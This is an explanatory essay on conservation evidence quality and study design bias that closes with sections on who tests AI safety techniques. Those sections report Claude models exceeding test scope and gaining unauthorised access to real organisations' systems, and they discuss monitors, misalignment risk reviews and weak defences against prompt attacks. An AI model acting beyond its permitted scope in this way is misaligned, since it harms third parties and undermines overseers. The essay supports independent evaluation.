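In the 2020 paper, Christie and colleagues classified 4,260 studies in the Conservation Evidence database. Only 23% used BACI or either of the randomised designs. The figure was 36% for 1,009 social science studies of subjects such as education and crime, so conservation was behind, but not by a huge amount.

They also tested how much the choice of design mattered in real data. They asked other researchers for the raw data from BACI studies and obtained 49 datasets containing 1,036 responses, where a response is one measurement of one species, such as its density. They analysed each response several times, leaving out part of the data to imitate a simpler design. A BACI study becomes a before-after study without the untreated sites, and a control-impact study without the earlier counts. Since every version came from the same fieldwork, differences in species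 or location could not explain the disagreements between the designs.

For about 30% of responses, whether the result was statistically significant depended on the design. In the datasets without random assignment, the before-after and control-impact estimates had opposite signs for 37% of responses. Most of these conflicts involved uncertain estimates, and the two designs gave significant results with opposite signs for only 2%.

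The 30% figure reflects noise as well as bias. Even in the randomised datasets, where neither design should be biased, the standard BACI calculation and the control-impact comparison disagreed about significance for 27% of responses. Noise must explain much of that disagreement, since a small change in an estimate can move it across the significance threshold. In an exception to the general pattern, the BACI results were usually very close to the control-impact results when the team analysed the BACI data by covariance adjustment, which uses the earlier counts to predict the later ones instead of subtracting them.

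The team fitted a statistical model to all the estimates to separate bias from noise. In the datasets without random assignment, the bias of the before-after design had a standard deviation of 0.645 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to an error of nearly twofold in either direction. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.700, so the bias was almost as large as the effects researchers were trying to measure. The standard deviation of the bias was much lower for control-impact (0.091) and the standard BACI calculation (0.017), whose uncertainty ranges overlapped.

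This puts the control-impact design far ahead of before-after, whereas the two were almost level in the simulation. The evidence against before-after studies is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact ranking. Christie and colleagues advise treating their numbers with caution, because the model assumes that each design's errors average out to zero across datasets, an assumption they could not check. Their estimates may also exaggerate the bias, since researchers may have chosen BACI specifically where they expected a simpler design to fail.

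Conservation study designs have improved over time. *Are we getting better at knowing what actually works in conservation* (Staples, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 8,500 studies in the Conservation Evidence database, covering over 50 years. After-only designs fell from 74% of studies in 1970 to 33% in 2023. Randomised trials were extremely rare in the 1970s and now make up about 15%. Control-impact has become the most common design, so much of the newer evidence still depends on the treated and untreated groups having been alike at the start.

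The better studies are also unevenly spread. Most come from North America, Western Europe and Australasia, and many African countries with rich wildlife have few or none. Studies in languages other than English tend to have weaker designs, even after allowing for national income and other differences. Researchers use randomised experiments much more often for soils and habitats than for animals, which is understandable because animals move around. A reviewer who accepted only strong designs would therefore discard much of the evidence from the places that need it most.

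Money and timing explain some of the weakness. A researcher who arrives after the work has begun cannot collect earlier counts, and short grants leave little time to collect them beforehand. O'Garra also notes in the Mongabay commentary that funders often ask how many rangers a project hired or workshops it held, without requiring evidence that forests or wildlife did better as a result.

Staples does not recommend randomised trials everywhere, because a trial may mean withholding help from an endangered population. Adding just one well-matched untreated site, or collecting data before the action starts, can improve a study a good deal. In the simulation, either addition raised the chance of getting the direction right from about a half to about three quarters. That gain is an average, but the lapwing manager would still have got −2 by adding only earlier counts, or +10 by adding only untreated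 meadows.

### What happened to the estimates for protected areas

Protected areas show how design bias can distort the evaluation of a major policy. Parks tend to be remote, so simple comparisons with unprotected forest mostly err in the same direction, and averaging many of them would not cancel out the error.

Andam and colleagues estimated the size of this error in Costa Rica between 1960 and 1997 by matching protected forest with similar unprotected forest. They concluded that protection prevented the clearing of about 10% of the protected forest. Conventional methods overestimated the avoided clearing by more than 65%, which would turn a true figure of 10% into more than 16.5%. The team also found that protection pushed a negligible amount of clearing into neighbouring forests.

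*Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* summarises several later studies that also found fairly small effects. Protection reduced deforestation by an average of 2% in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2008, and by about 1% in Costa Rica between 2000 and 2005. These periods are much shorter than the 37 years that Andam and colleagues studied, so the figures are not directly comparable. In Brazil, protection had more effect near cities and transport routes, where the pressure to clear forest was greater. In Chile, protected areas lost less forest than private land, but not less than other public land.

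Correcting for location can raise or lower the estimated benefit of parks. *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover* reports that matching lowered the estimate in Indonesia, Malaysia and Myanmar, left it about the same in Laos and the Philippines, and raised it in Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia. An analyst therefore cannot correct a naive estimate by subtracting a standard amount.

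Researchers must also choose how to match sites. *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design* compared several ways of pairing protected and unprotected sites in Colombia. On average, the best procedure made the pairs similar on 95% of the measured variables, and the worst on only 33%. The estimated benefit of protection varied with the procedure. This variation is modelling bias, since the forests were the same and only the analysis differed. According to the best estimates, deforestation was 40% lower inside the protected areas than in matched unprotected sites.

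Matching also cannot account for differences that nobody measured. Data from before protection help, because they can show whether the matched sites were alike. In *Still Money for Nothing*, Caruana, Bull and colleagues (2026) reviewed 614 evaluations of protected areas from the past two decades to see how often researchers had taken such precautions. Paul Ferraro, who issued the original "money for nothing" warning with Pattanayak in 2006, took part in the review.

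Half of the evaluations used after-only, before-after or simple control-impact designs, although the share fell to about a third in the last five years. The other half formally tried to rule out other explanations, mostly by matching or similar methods. Only 20.5% of all the evaluations did this and also had data from before protection. None had assigned protection at random. In *RCTs in the wild*, Pynegar, Booth and colleagues argue that conservationists could use randomised trials more widely, but accept that they are not always appropriate.

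Caruana and colleagues also checked how openly the 308 more careful studies dealt with their assumptions. Most (83%) stated that the protected and unprotected sites had to be comparable, but only 30% tested whether comparability was plausible, and only 23% examined whether protecting one site had affected others. Three of the 308 registered their plans in advance, and one included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, even though the people who run a protected area sometimes help evaluate it.

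Even a sound estimate may not measure the effect a government needs to know. Those of these studies that specified which effect they were estimating usually estimated the effect of protection on land that was already protected. A minister planning new parks needs to know what protection would do elsewhere. If the existing parks are mostly remote, their small average effect could badly understate the value of a new park beside a road.

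## Has collecting the evidence made conservation more effective?

A sound estimate of what parks or fences achieve helps wildlife only if somebody acts on it. People who say that evidence-based conservation works may mean that managers change their plans when they see evidence, that organisations routinely consult it, or that wildlife does better as a result. There is reasonable evidence that managers change their minds, some evidence that organisations are slowly adopting the practice, and very little evidence on whether wildlife has benefited.

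### Do managers change their plans?

The survey of managers about 28 ways of protecting birds from predators tested whether evidence changes their minds. Walsh and colleagues asked conservation practitioners which of the actions they had heard of or used. They then sent participants the relevant part of the Conservation Evidence bird synopsis, which was still unpublished, and asked whether reading it had made them more or less likely to use each action. The 92 people who completed both stages came from 26 countries, mainly the UK, New Zealand and Australia. They had worked in conservation for an average of 18.5 years, but had on average heard of only 57% of the actions and used 19%.

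The 92 participants changed their opinion on an average of 45.7% of the actions, and 85 of them changed it on at least one. They mostly became more willing to use actions with good results and less willing to use those with poor ones. For example, 47% said they would be more likely to use artificial nests that discourage predators, and 78% of those people had never used them. Many who did not change their minds already agreed with the evidence. Among those whose view of controlling mammals on islands stayed the same, 69% had already done it.

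The managers also became less likely to use actions that nobody had tested. That seems sensible for spreading lion dung to keep cats away, but less so for keeping pet cats indoors at night, where some managers may have taken "no evidence" to mean "doesn't work".

People with longer careers changed their minds less often, although they had known no more about the research beforehand than others had. They may have found good methods by trial and error or been relying on outdated information. The survey could not distinguish between the two.

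The study also measured only what people said they would do. Walsh and colleagues recruited by asking participants to pass the survey on, so people who distrust research probably took part less often. Participants knew that researchers were studying them and may have wanted to please them. Two of the three researchers, Dicks and Sutherland, had also helped to write the synopsis being tested. The study had no control group of managers who answered the same questions without reading the evidence.

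A medical trial gives some idea of how much a control group matters. In the trial, by McGowan, Hogg and colleagues (2008) and summarised by Walsh and colleagues, doctors could send clinical questions to a library search service. Among doctors who received answers, 63% of decisions improved, compared with 15% among those who asked but received none. The answers therefore account for about 48 percentage points of the improvement.

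Actual decisions may also change less than opinions. When Lucas and colleagues (2004) gave hospital doctors research relevant to their own patients, the doctors changed 18% of their treatment decisions. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but a doctor who changes a patient's treatment commits to more than a manager who ticks "more likely" on a form. The 45.7% is probably an upper limit on how much practice would change among managers like these.

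### Have organisations adopted the practice?

Researchers could find out by reading a new set of management plans, as Pullin did two decades ago. Christie (2026), in *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based*, describes a study that used a signal that was easier to collect. The researchers searched about 162,000 job adverts from 2002 to 2025, as well as scientific papers and reports and guidance for practitioners, for phrases about using evidence to make decisions.

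Mentions of evidence-based practice increased in all three sources, and fastest in the job adverts, where they grew by 13–16% a year. But they started from a very low level, and in recent years only 2–6% of adverts, from 5–8% of organisations, included them. Public bodies mentioned evidence-based practice more often than charities or private companies did.

The researchers also fitted the data to a standard model of how new ideas spread, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. They estimated from this that about 90% of organisations may never adopt the practice. I give that forecast little weight, and the researchers call it uncertain. The share of organisations mentioning evidence has been growing by about 13% a year, and at that rate it would pass 10% within two to six years.

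Job adverts are an indirect measure of what organisations do. A wildlife trust might consult the research before every decision but never mention it when advertising for a warden. Another might put "evidence-based" in every advert because the phrase has become fashionable. Christie uses the term "evidence-washing" for this second problem, claiming to use evidence without changing how decisions are made.

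Adoption has been slow. In February 2026, Martin, Amirmohammedi and colleagues, in *Factors influencing the use of scientific evidence in conservation practice and policy*, mapped 167 studies of what leads people to use or ignore evidence. The most common factor was the relationship between scientists and decision-makers, which came up in 50% of the studies. Next were the evidence's relevance to the decision (48%), the organisation's staff, time and money (35%), and the social, political and economic context (33%). Access to the evidence came up in 29%, and difficulty in finding it in fewer than 10%.

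This seems to conflict with Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that access is one of the main barriers, but they gave a summary to people who had agreed to spend time reading it, so their participants had time and interest that many staff lack. A free database is little help to a warden who has no time to use it or who finds only studies from another continent.

The percentages show how often a factor came up, not how much it matters. The studies relied on interviews, surveys, workshops and documents, so they mostly record what people believe influences them. We can't infer from them whether evidence use would rise if, say, an organisation hired someone to keep in touch with researchers. The map also included only studies in English, and only 28% of them covered policymakers, so it provides more evidence about managers.

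### Has wildlife benefited?

Evidence-based conservation justifies its cost only if it leads to better outcomes for the money spent, including staff time spent finding and reading evidence. Christie, Martin and Taylor (2025), in *The impact and return-on-investment of evidence-based practice in conservation and environmental management*, set out a plan to search for studies of whether it does. They did not know whether any substantial evidence existed.

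The team's preliminary searches returned more than 13,000 records from one database alone, but identified only three relevant papers to start from across all the databases. One was the survey by Walsh and colleagues, which measured intentions rather than effects on wildlife. The team planned to train screening software on examples of relevant papers and, because three were too few, intended to have a language model write 22 invented ones. The full search may well find other relevant papers. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the finished review.

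Medicine has had longer to collect this evidence, yet Christie and colleagues found only one review, published in 2023, of the outcomes and financial returns of evidence-based practice in healthcare. Its studies had mixed results, but patients did better overall. Only 19% of the studies reported a financial return, and 94% of those found that the practice paid for itself. This is encouraging for hospitals, although those that lost money on it may have been less likely to publish the figures. Conservation has weaker studies to draw on and less money for staff to consult them, so the benefits could be smaller there.

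Some cases suggest how wildlife might gain from evidence. In *Calling for a new agenda for conservation science to create evidence-informed policy*, Rose, Amano and colleagues describe the British bat gantries, structures meant to guide bats over roads at a height that avoids traffic. The authorities decided to spend a further £1 million on them after studies had shown that they didn't work. Rose and colleagues also mention amphibian tunnels under roads, where research on length, diameter, water and lighting helps builders get the design right.

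The gantries show that ignoring evidence can waste money. A better decision would have helped bats only if the money had gone to something that worked. The tunnels are a more direct example of how evidence can benefit wildlife, because a better design will help amphibians if they use the tunnels.

Nigel Taylor and colleagues wrote a perspective article on this question for the British Ecological Society's special issue on 20 years of evidence-based conservation. According to Conservation Evidence, whose team Taylor belongs to, they explain how evidence can make conservation more effective, or cheaper for the same result, and present case studies where it clearly has. They also warn that using evidence doesn't always improve outcomes, especially when people do it badly, and that the right amount to spend on it depends on the decision. Such case studies show that evidence can help but not how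 often it does, because examples chosen for their success leave out the times when a manager read the research and nothing improved.

Any benefit to wildlife is hard to detect partly because it depends on several steps. A manager has to read the summary of the evidence, change a decision and find the money to carry it out, and the new action then has to work better than the old one at that site. If reading summaries changes a manager's mind about 46% of actions, half of those changes are carried out, and the new action is better 60% of the time, then only about 14% of the original choices end up better (0.46 × 0.5 × 0.6), and some others may end up worse. The last two figures are invented, but they show why a large change in opinion could produce a modest change in bird numbers, which researchers would need to study many reserves to detect.

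In a direct test, researchers would give randomly chosen reserves help with using evidence, then count the wildlife on all the reserves for several years. The help would have to be something like training or an adviser, because anyone can now read the evidence summaries online, including the staff of reserves in the control group. Until someone runs such a test, people who want to copy the method in other fields, including AI safety, can argue that it should improve results but cannot cite measured gains in wildlife.

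### What do the critics say?

Adams and Sandbrook (2013), in *Conservation, evidence and policy*, argued that the movement neglected local knowledge, and that evidence is never neutral once it is used in policy. A herder may know which pastures flood and when wolves come down from the hills, but reviewers won't find that in journals. If they count only published studies, they may give a manager in London more say over a pasture than the people who have grazed it for generations.

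Supporters of evidence-based conservation have accepted much of this. The broad definition of evidence that Salafsky and colleagues proposed can include local and Indigenous knowledge, and some people now prefer the term "evidence-informed", which suggests that research is one influence among several. In *Delivering effective conservation practice*, Wightman, Cremona and Cooke (2026) urge funders to consider Indigenous and local knowledge and qualitative material such as interviews. But the Conservation Evidence database still includes only studies that measured an effect in numbers, so managers who rely on it have to look elsewhere for local knowledge such as a herder's.

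Walsh and colleagues found some support for trusting practitioners. Before reading the synopsis, managers were already more likely to have used the actions that the expert panel scored as effective. Experience and advice from colleagues had evidently helped them choose fairly well, although some of that advice may have come from research.

Local knowledge is probably most reliable on facts about a place, such as whether an island has cats. It is less reliable on what would happen if the place were managed differently. Someone who has grazed sheep on a meadow every year knows a great deal about grazed meadows but has never seen that one without sheep. This is a reason to run a test and to involve local people in designing it.

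The political objection is harder to answer. Rose and colleagues discuss a survey that asked 758 researchers, practitioners and people in policy positions from 68 countries what prevents evidence from influencing policy. The leading answer was that conservation is not a political priority. Wightman and colleagues likewise say that progress often stalls because nobody has presented the evidence persuasively enough to change people's behaviour. If they are right, publishing more summaries of the evidence will have little effect on a government that wants to build a road regardless of the harm to wildlife.

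Governments may also use evidence to defend decisions they have already made. Martin and colleagues call this "symbolic" use, to distinguish it from using evidence to make a decision or to understand a problem better. They counted all three as use, which is reasonable for a map of the research, but by that definition an organisation can use more evidence without changing its decisions.

Rose and colleagues concluded that the political barriers can probably be overcome. They point to the attention politicians gave to plastic pollution after the BBC series *Blue Planet II*, and to the Chinese government's decision to protect coastal wetlands on the Yellow Sea. They think the usual remedies, such as closer contact between scientists and officials, would help if people used them. But universities seldom reward academics for advising governments, and officials have little time to listen.

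These examples show that governments sometimes act to protect nature, but not that they did so because of evidence about what works. A television series can make people want to tackle plastic without showing which measure removes the most of it. The political objection therefore seems strongest for large decisions, such as whether to build a road or create a park. It is weaker when a warden is choosing between two kinds of fence, because the warden usually wants the one that works and can put it up without a minister's approval.

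### What are supporters doing about it?

For most of its history, the movement concentrated on collecting tests that already existed. Its supporters are now also trying to get more tests done, partly through the organisations that pay for conservation. Smith, Ockendon and colleagues (2026), in *Role of funders in embedding tests in conservation practice*, brought together 25 people from 18 funding organisations, a funders' network and Conservation Evidence. By a test, they mean a trial of one specific action within a project, such as a way of planting trees. They don't mean an evaluation of the whole project. They identified 11 approaches:

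| What the funder does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Tells applicants that including a test will improve their chances | Some will propose unsuitable tests or waste time on failed bids |
| Requires a test in every proposal | Good projects where a test is impractical may not apply |
| Offers optional money for a test on the application form | Few may ask, or the test may fit poorly with the project |
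| Makes a provisional award, then develops a test with the applicant | Both sides need staff time and a flexible budget |
| Lets successful applicants apply for extra money for a test | The extra stage may delay the project |
| Picks suitable projects and offers them money for a test | The funder's staff have to do the searching |
| Standardises monitoring so that projects are comparable | There must be many similar projects |
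| Gives unrestricted money to organisations with a record of testing | A given grant may not lead to a test |
| Tells the organisations it supports that it expects tests where appropriate | The funder may struggle to check |
| Asks experts to identify gaps, then pays for tests to fill them | It is hard to organise, and groups may compete instead of cooperating |
| Supports an outside unit that advises on tests | The unit needs its own funding and may impose its views |

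The People's Trust for Endangered Species, a British charity, takes the first approach. The Endangered Landscapes & Seascapes Programme, which funds large restoration projects, develops tests with applicants after provisionally awarding them funding. Since 2018 it has asked every project it funds to include at least one test.

A project the programme funds in the Scottish Cairngorms shows how small such a test can be. The project was planting tree seedlings over large areas, which is slow and expensive. Its staff wanted to know whether clearing the ground vegetation would let trees grow back by themselves. They planned to clear six plots, each 20 metres square, leave six matched plots beside them uncleared, and count the seedlings in all 12 every two years. Smith and colleagues put the extra work at 22.5 days, including two weeks to analyse and write up the results.

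This is a control-impact design, since the plan includes no seedling count before the clearing. It also doesn't specify how the staff would choose which plot in each pair to clear. They could make it a randomised trial with almost no extra effort by tossing a coin for each pair.

Some funders support spending 1–3% of a grant on testing. For a £200,000 grant, that is £2,000 to £6,000, which could pay for something like the Cairngorms test but not for a large study over many years. Grants usually last two to five years, but a new wood may take decades to attract the birds it was planted for. Smith and colleagues suggest measuring an earlier outcome, such as tree growth, where there is evidence that it leads to the final one. Without that evidence, the funder would be paying for another surrogate measure.

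Smith and colleagues also worry that funders may favour simple projects that are easy to test over complicated ones that would do more good. One remedy they suggest is to choose projects on their conservation merits first and discuss tests afterwards. They accept that many projects should not be tested, either because the answer is already known or because the staff lack the skills or resources to run a sound test. Wightman and colleagues add that well-tested work is often the hardest to get funded, because funders like novelty. Funders who take evidence seriously should sometimes pay for work that has been done before.

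Conservation Evidence also asks organisations to commit formally as "Evidence Champions", and Rebecca Smith reports in *Evidence Champions* that more than 60 have done so. To join, a conservation organisation must meet at least four criteria on a checklist of ways to use evidence, and a funder must meet at least one. Both sign an agreement to make evidence part of their work. Scientific journals can join by asking authors who test an action to explain how their study builds on earlier ones.

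The Conservation Evidence team reviews the champions every year. Seven of the 11 conservation organisations it had reviewed so far in 2026 had met more of the checklist's criteria since the year before. Members have looked for chances to test deer repellent on regrowing trees, different den boxes for pine martens, and signs asking visitors to keep their dogs away from ground-nesting birds. The organisations that volunteer are probably the keenest, so their progress is weak evidence about the rest of the field. The checklist also measures how organisations work rather than how their wildlife is doing.

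The *Conservation Evidence Journal* exists to give practitioners somewhere to publish their tests, and it supplies a template article to make writing easier. Recent papers cover swamp deer in India and eels in Canada. The team also hopes to set up a small Conservation Testing Lab to help practitioners and funders design tests of particular actions.

But a journal can publish only the results that people submit. Wightman and colleagues warn that grant holders who think funders want to hear only about successes will report only successes, and they ask funders to value lessons from failure just as much. Published failures would be especially useful to the expert panels, which can currently rule out very few actions confidently.

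## Who tests AI safety techniques, and do outsiders get the same results?

AI developers appear to run most of the tests of their own safety techniques, and they have much the same reason as grant holders to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. A *developer evaluation* is a test of a safety technique or model by the organisation that made it. An *independent evaluation* is a test by people who didn't make the technique or model and whose verdict doesn't depend on its maker. Many evaluations fall between the two, such as when a developer hires a security firm to attack its model but keeps the right to decide what the firm can publish.

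### How much of the testing do developers do?

Nobody seems to have counted tests of AI safety techniques by who ran them, so the evidence is indirect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says its members test safeguards both individually and together. For example, they measure what share of dangerous requests a monitor catches and how many of its alarms are false. They test safeguards together because a monitor may catch a request that gets past refusal training. Company staff do some of this work, but developers also hire outside firms to attack their systems, give selected researchers special access, and pay people who report weaknesses.

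The Forum accepts that internal teams may miss problems because of their organisation's biases. Outsiders are less likely to share those biases, but the developer still chooses the firm, selects the researchers or decides which weaknesses earn a reward. The Forum also says the field lacks reliable ways to assess alignment training, which is meant to give a model the goals and behaviour its developers want. Bringing in more outsiders would not solve that problem by itself.

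Outsiders do far more of the testing on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Results that came only from the developer made up 0.8% of the total on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

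It can still be true that developers do most of the safety testing, because the collection draws partly on public leaderboards, where one outside group may run the same benchmark on hundreds of models. The resulting scores show how each finished model behaves, but not how much refusal training or data filtering contributed. Measuring that contribution requires a version of the model without the technique, which the developer usually has and the outside groups did not.

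Few people check anyone else's results, even on benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers who doubted it had nothing to compare it with.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares how fully developers and outsiders report their tests on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and offensive content. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Scores ranged from 0, for no test, to 3, for enough detail to understand the test properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

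The gap between developers' and outsiders' scores is partly due to how the team found its material. The team searched for outside studies of each subject, so outsiders who had tested nothing were left out of the comparison, while developers who reported nothing scored 0. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting was, not whether the tests were sound. The team excluded government and nonprofit tests for dangers such as biological weapons.

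The study's interviews reveal more about motives. One person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations are often run only if they help people adopt the product, directly affect business figures or are required by regulation. Another said that companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. The team interviewed only ten people, but their accounts fit the published record, which shows that some developers reported less about bias and environmental impact as they released new models.

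### How can an honest test mislead?

A developer can get a result that is too favourable without hiding anything, because its own staff choose the test. They tend to choose attacks they already know about, which are also the attacks they built the safeguard to stop. For example, a team that has trained a model to refuse plainly worded requests for weapons recipes may test it with more requests of that kind. The team would then learn little about how the model responds when someone splits the question into ten innocent-looking parts.

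The choice of comparison can also make a technique look better than it is. Almost any monitor looks good compared with no monitor. A developer deciding whether to install a new one needs to know whether it catches more than the current monitor with the same number of false alarms.

The decision about when to stop testing can matter even more. Suppose a monitor misses one attack in ten, and the team tries it on 20 attacks. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The team makes a small change, tests the monitor on 20 new attacks, and repeats this until it gets a perfect score or has tried ten times. Even if none of the changes makes any difference, the chance of at least one perfect score is

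1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73.

If the team reports only the last test, readers will see a monitor that caught every attack. The team may sincerely believe that its final change fixed the problem. It could check by testing the finished monitor on attacks set aside at the start.

Unpublished failures can mislead readers about AI safety techniques, as they do in conservation. If a developer tries twelve techniques and publishes only the three that did well, all three reports may be accurate, but other developers may spend money trying the nine that failed.

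Developers have good reasons to withhold some data, such as prompts that make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. But they also leave out details that would be safe to publish. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. For these, the developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of them.

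A technique that passes its tests may still not work as intended in the released product. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes such a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it did not notice it at the time, and outsiders could hardly have looked for it.

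### What medicine and conservation know about self-testing

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers on drug and medical device studies to measure how much results differ according to who paid for the study. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

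On the standard quality checks, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to groups and following them up, and better at concealing who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference. Some of it may be harmless, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed. Weak comparisons and unpublished trials could account for more of it.

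Reviewers of AI safety techniques should therefore record who ran and paid for each test, because grading the design alone may miss this kind of bias. The ratio of 1.27 may not apply to AI, though. In the United States, drug companies have to register many of their trials publicly and submit their data to the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to let them sell the drug. AI developers mostly don't work under such rules, so their tests of their own safeguards could be more biased than sponsored drug trials.

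Conservationists also test their own projects, as the Cairngorms staff planned to do, and evaluations of protected areas rarely include a conflict-of-interest statement. But wardens don't sell the fences they test, and they can usually switch to better ones without losing much. Outsiders who doubt a conservation result can often visit the reserve and count the birds themselves, whereas they need the developer's permission to check a result for an unreleased AI model.

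Cochrane has designed a study to deal with this problem for a different kind of AI product, tools that help reviewers screen papers and extract data. Cochrane noted that existing evaluations of these tools often relied on studies by their developers, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis*. It invited developers to submit tools, received 48 proposals, shortlisted two and put five more in reserve.

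Cochrane's review authors planned to try the tools on about 15 updates of existing reviews and compare the results with the usual work of two human reviewers. One protocol covers all the tools. The researchers define the performance measures and acceptable levels of uncertainty in advance, and can drop tools that do badly and add new ones during the study. They aimed to finish in the second half of 2026 and then write up the results.

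The developers supply the tools but don't choose the test, the comparison or the stopping point. They had some influence on which tools were included, because Cochrane considered existing evaluation evidence and performance claims when it ranked the proposals. A similar study could compare monitors from several AI developers on the same set of attacks. It would be harder to arrange, because AI developers often keep the workings of their safeguards secret from attackers, whereas companies that sell review tools want customers to see them.

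### What have outside checks found?

Different organisations often report different scores for the same model on the same measure. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where scores from different organisations could be compared, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Chance explains some of these differences, since the threshold doesn't account for how many questions each test included. Others probably arise because the organisations set up the test differently, but this is hard to confirm because so few of them report their settings.

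Outside checks of safety techniques are rarer, and some have had disappointing results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested published defences against attacks on language models and found that most were much weaker than their inventors had reported.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has instead reviewed developers' own arguments about risk. One chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, where a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe misalignment that it had missed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if it was wrong. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

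Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

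The reason for METR's verdict matters more than the verdict itself in judging which techniques work. If Anthropic's models were safe mostly because they couldn't do catastrophic harm, the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that the company's safeguards work. Similarly, seabirds on an island that rats have never reached will breed well whether or not the manager's rat poison is effective.

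The review was also an appraisal of a developer's evaluation, not a new test. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their own work as relatively lightweight. Their role was much like that of a reviewer who judges the design of a conservation study without repeating the fieldwork. Such a reviewer can spot a weak argument but may miss errors in the data, such as a wrong nest count.

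METR's other reviews of Anthropic's claims have been mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers thought the company had generally presented its evidence clearly, though they wanted more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI models automating research and development was very low.

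By November the disagreement had shifted to Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. A developer that makes this judgment itself has an obvious incentive to decide that its models haven't crossed it.

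Governments also run tests. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The test therefore revealed a problem with the model's behaviour, but it did not test whether those safeguards would have stopped the model.

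Developers sometimes find their own mistakes because an outsider has asked for data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

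Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it might have taken longer without METR's involvement. The case also shows that outsiders make mistakes. The same evaluation partner had built the tests in all four incidents. Claude had been told that the tests were a closed simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the open internet.

### What can outsiders see?

To measure the effect of a technique, a tester usually needs a version of the same model without it, and most outsiders can't get one.

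| Access | What an outsider can study | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the finished system behaves | The contribution of any one safeguard |
| A version with a safeguard switched off | The system with and without that safeguard | The effect of choices made earlier, such as data filtering |
| A model whose weights anyone can download | Whether safeguards survive deliberate retraining | Often the training data, and any monitor the developer runs on its own service |
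| Internal records and staff | Unpublished tests, incidents and monitoring | Freedom to publish everything |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run or alter the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may give safety researchers versions trained less to refuse requests, and that many give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. This access makes the tests tougher, but the developer still decides who gets it.

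Outsiders' access to AI companies' internal records has grown quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

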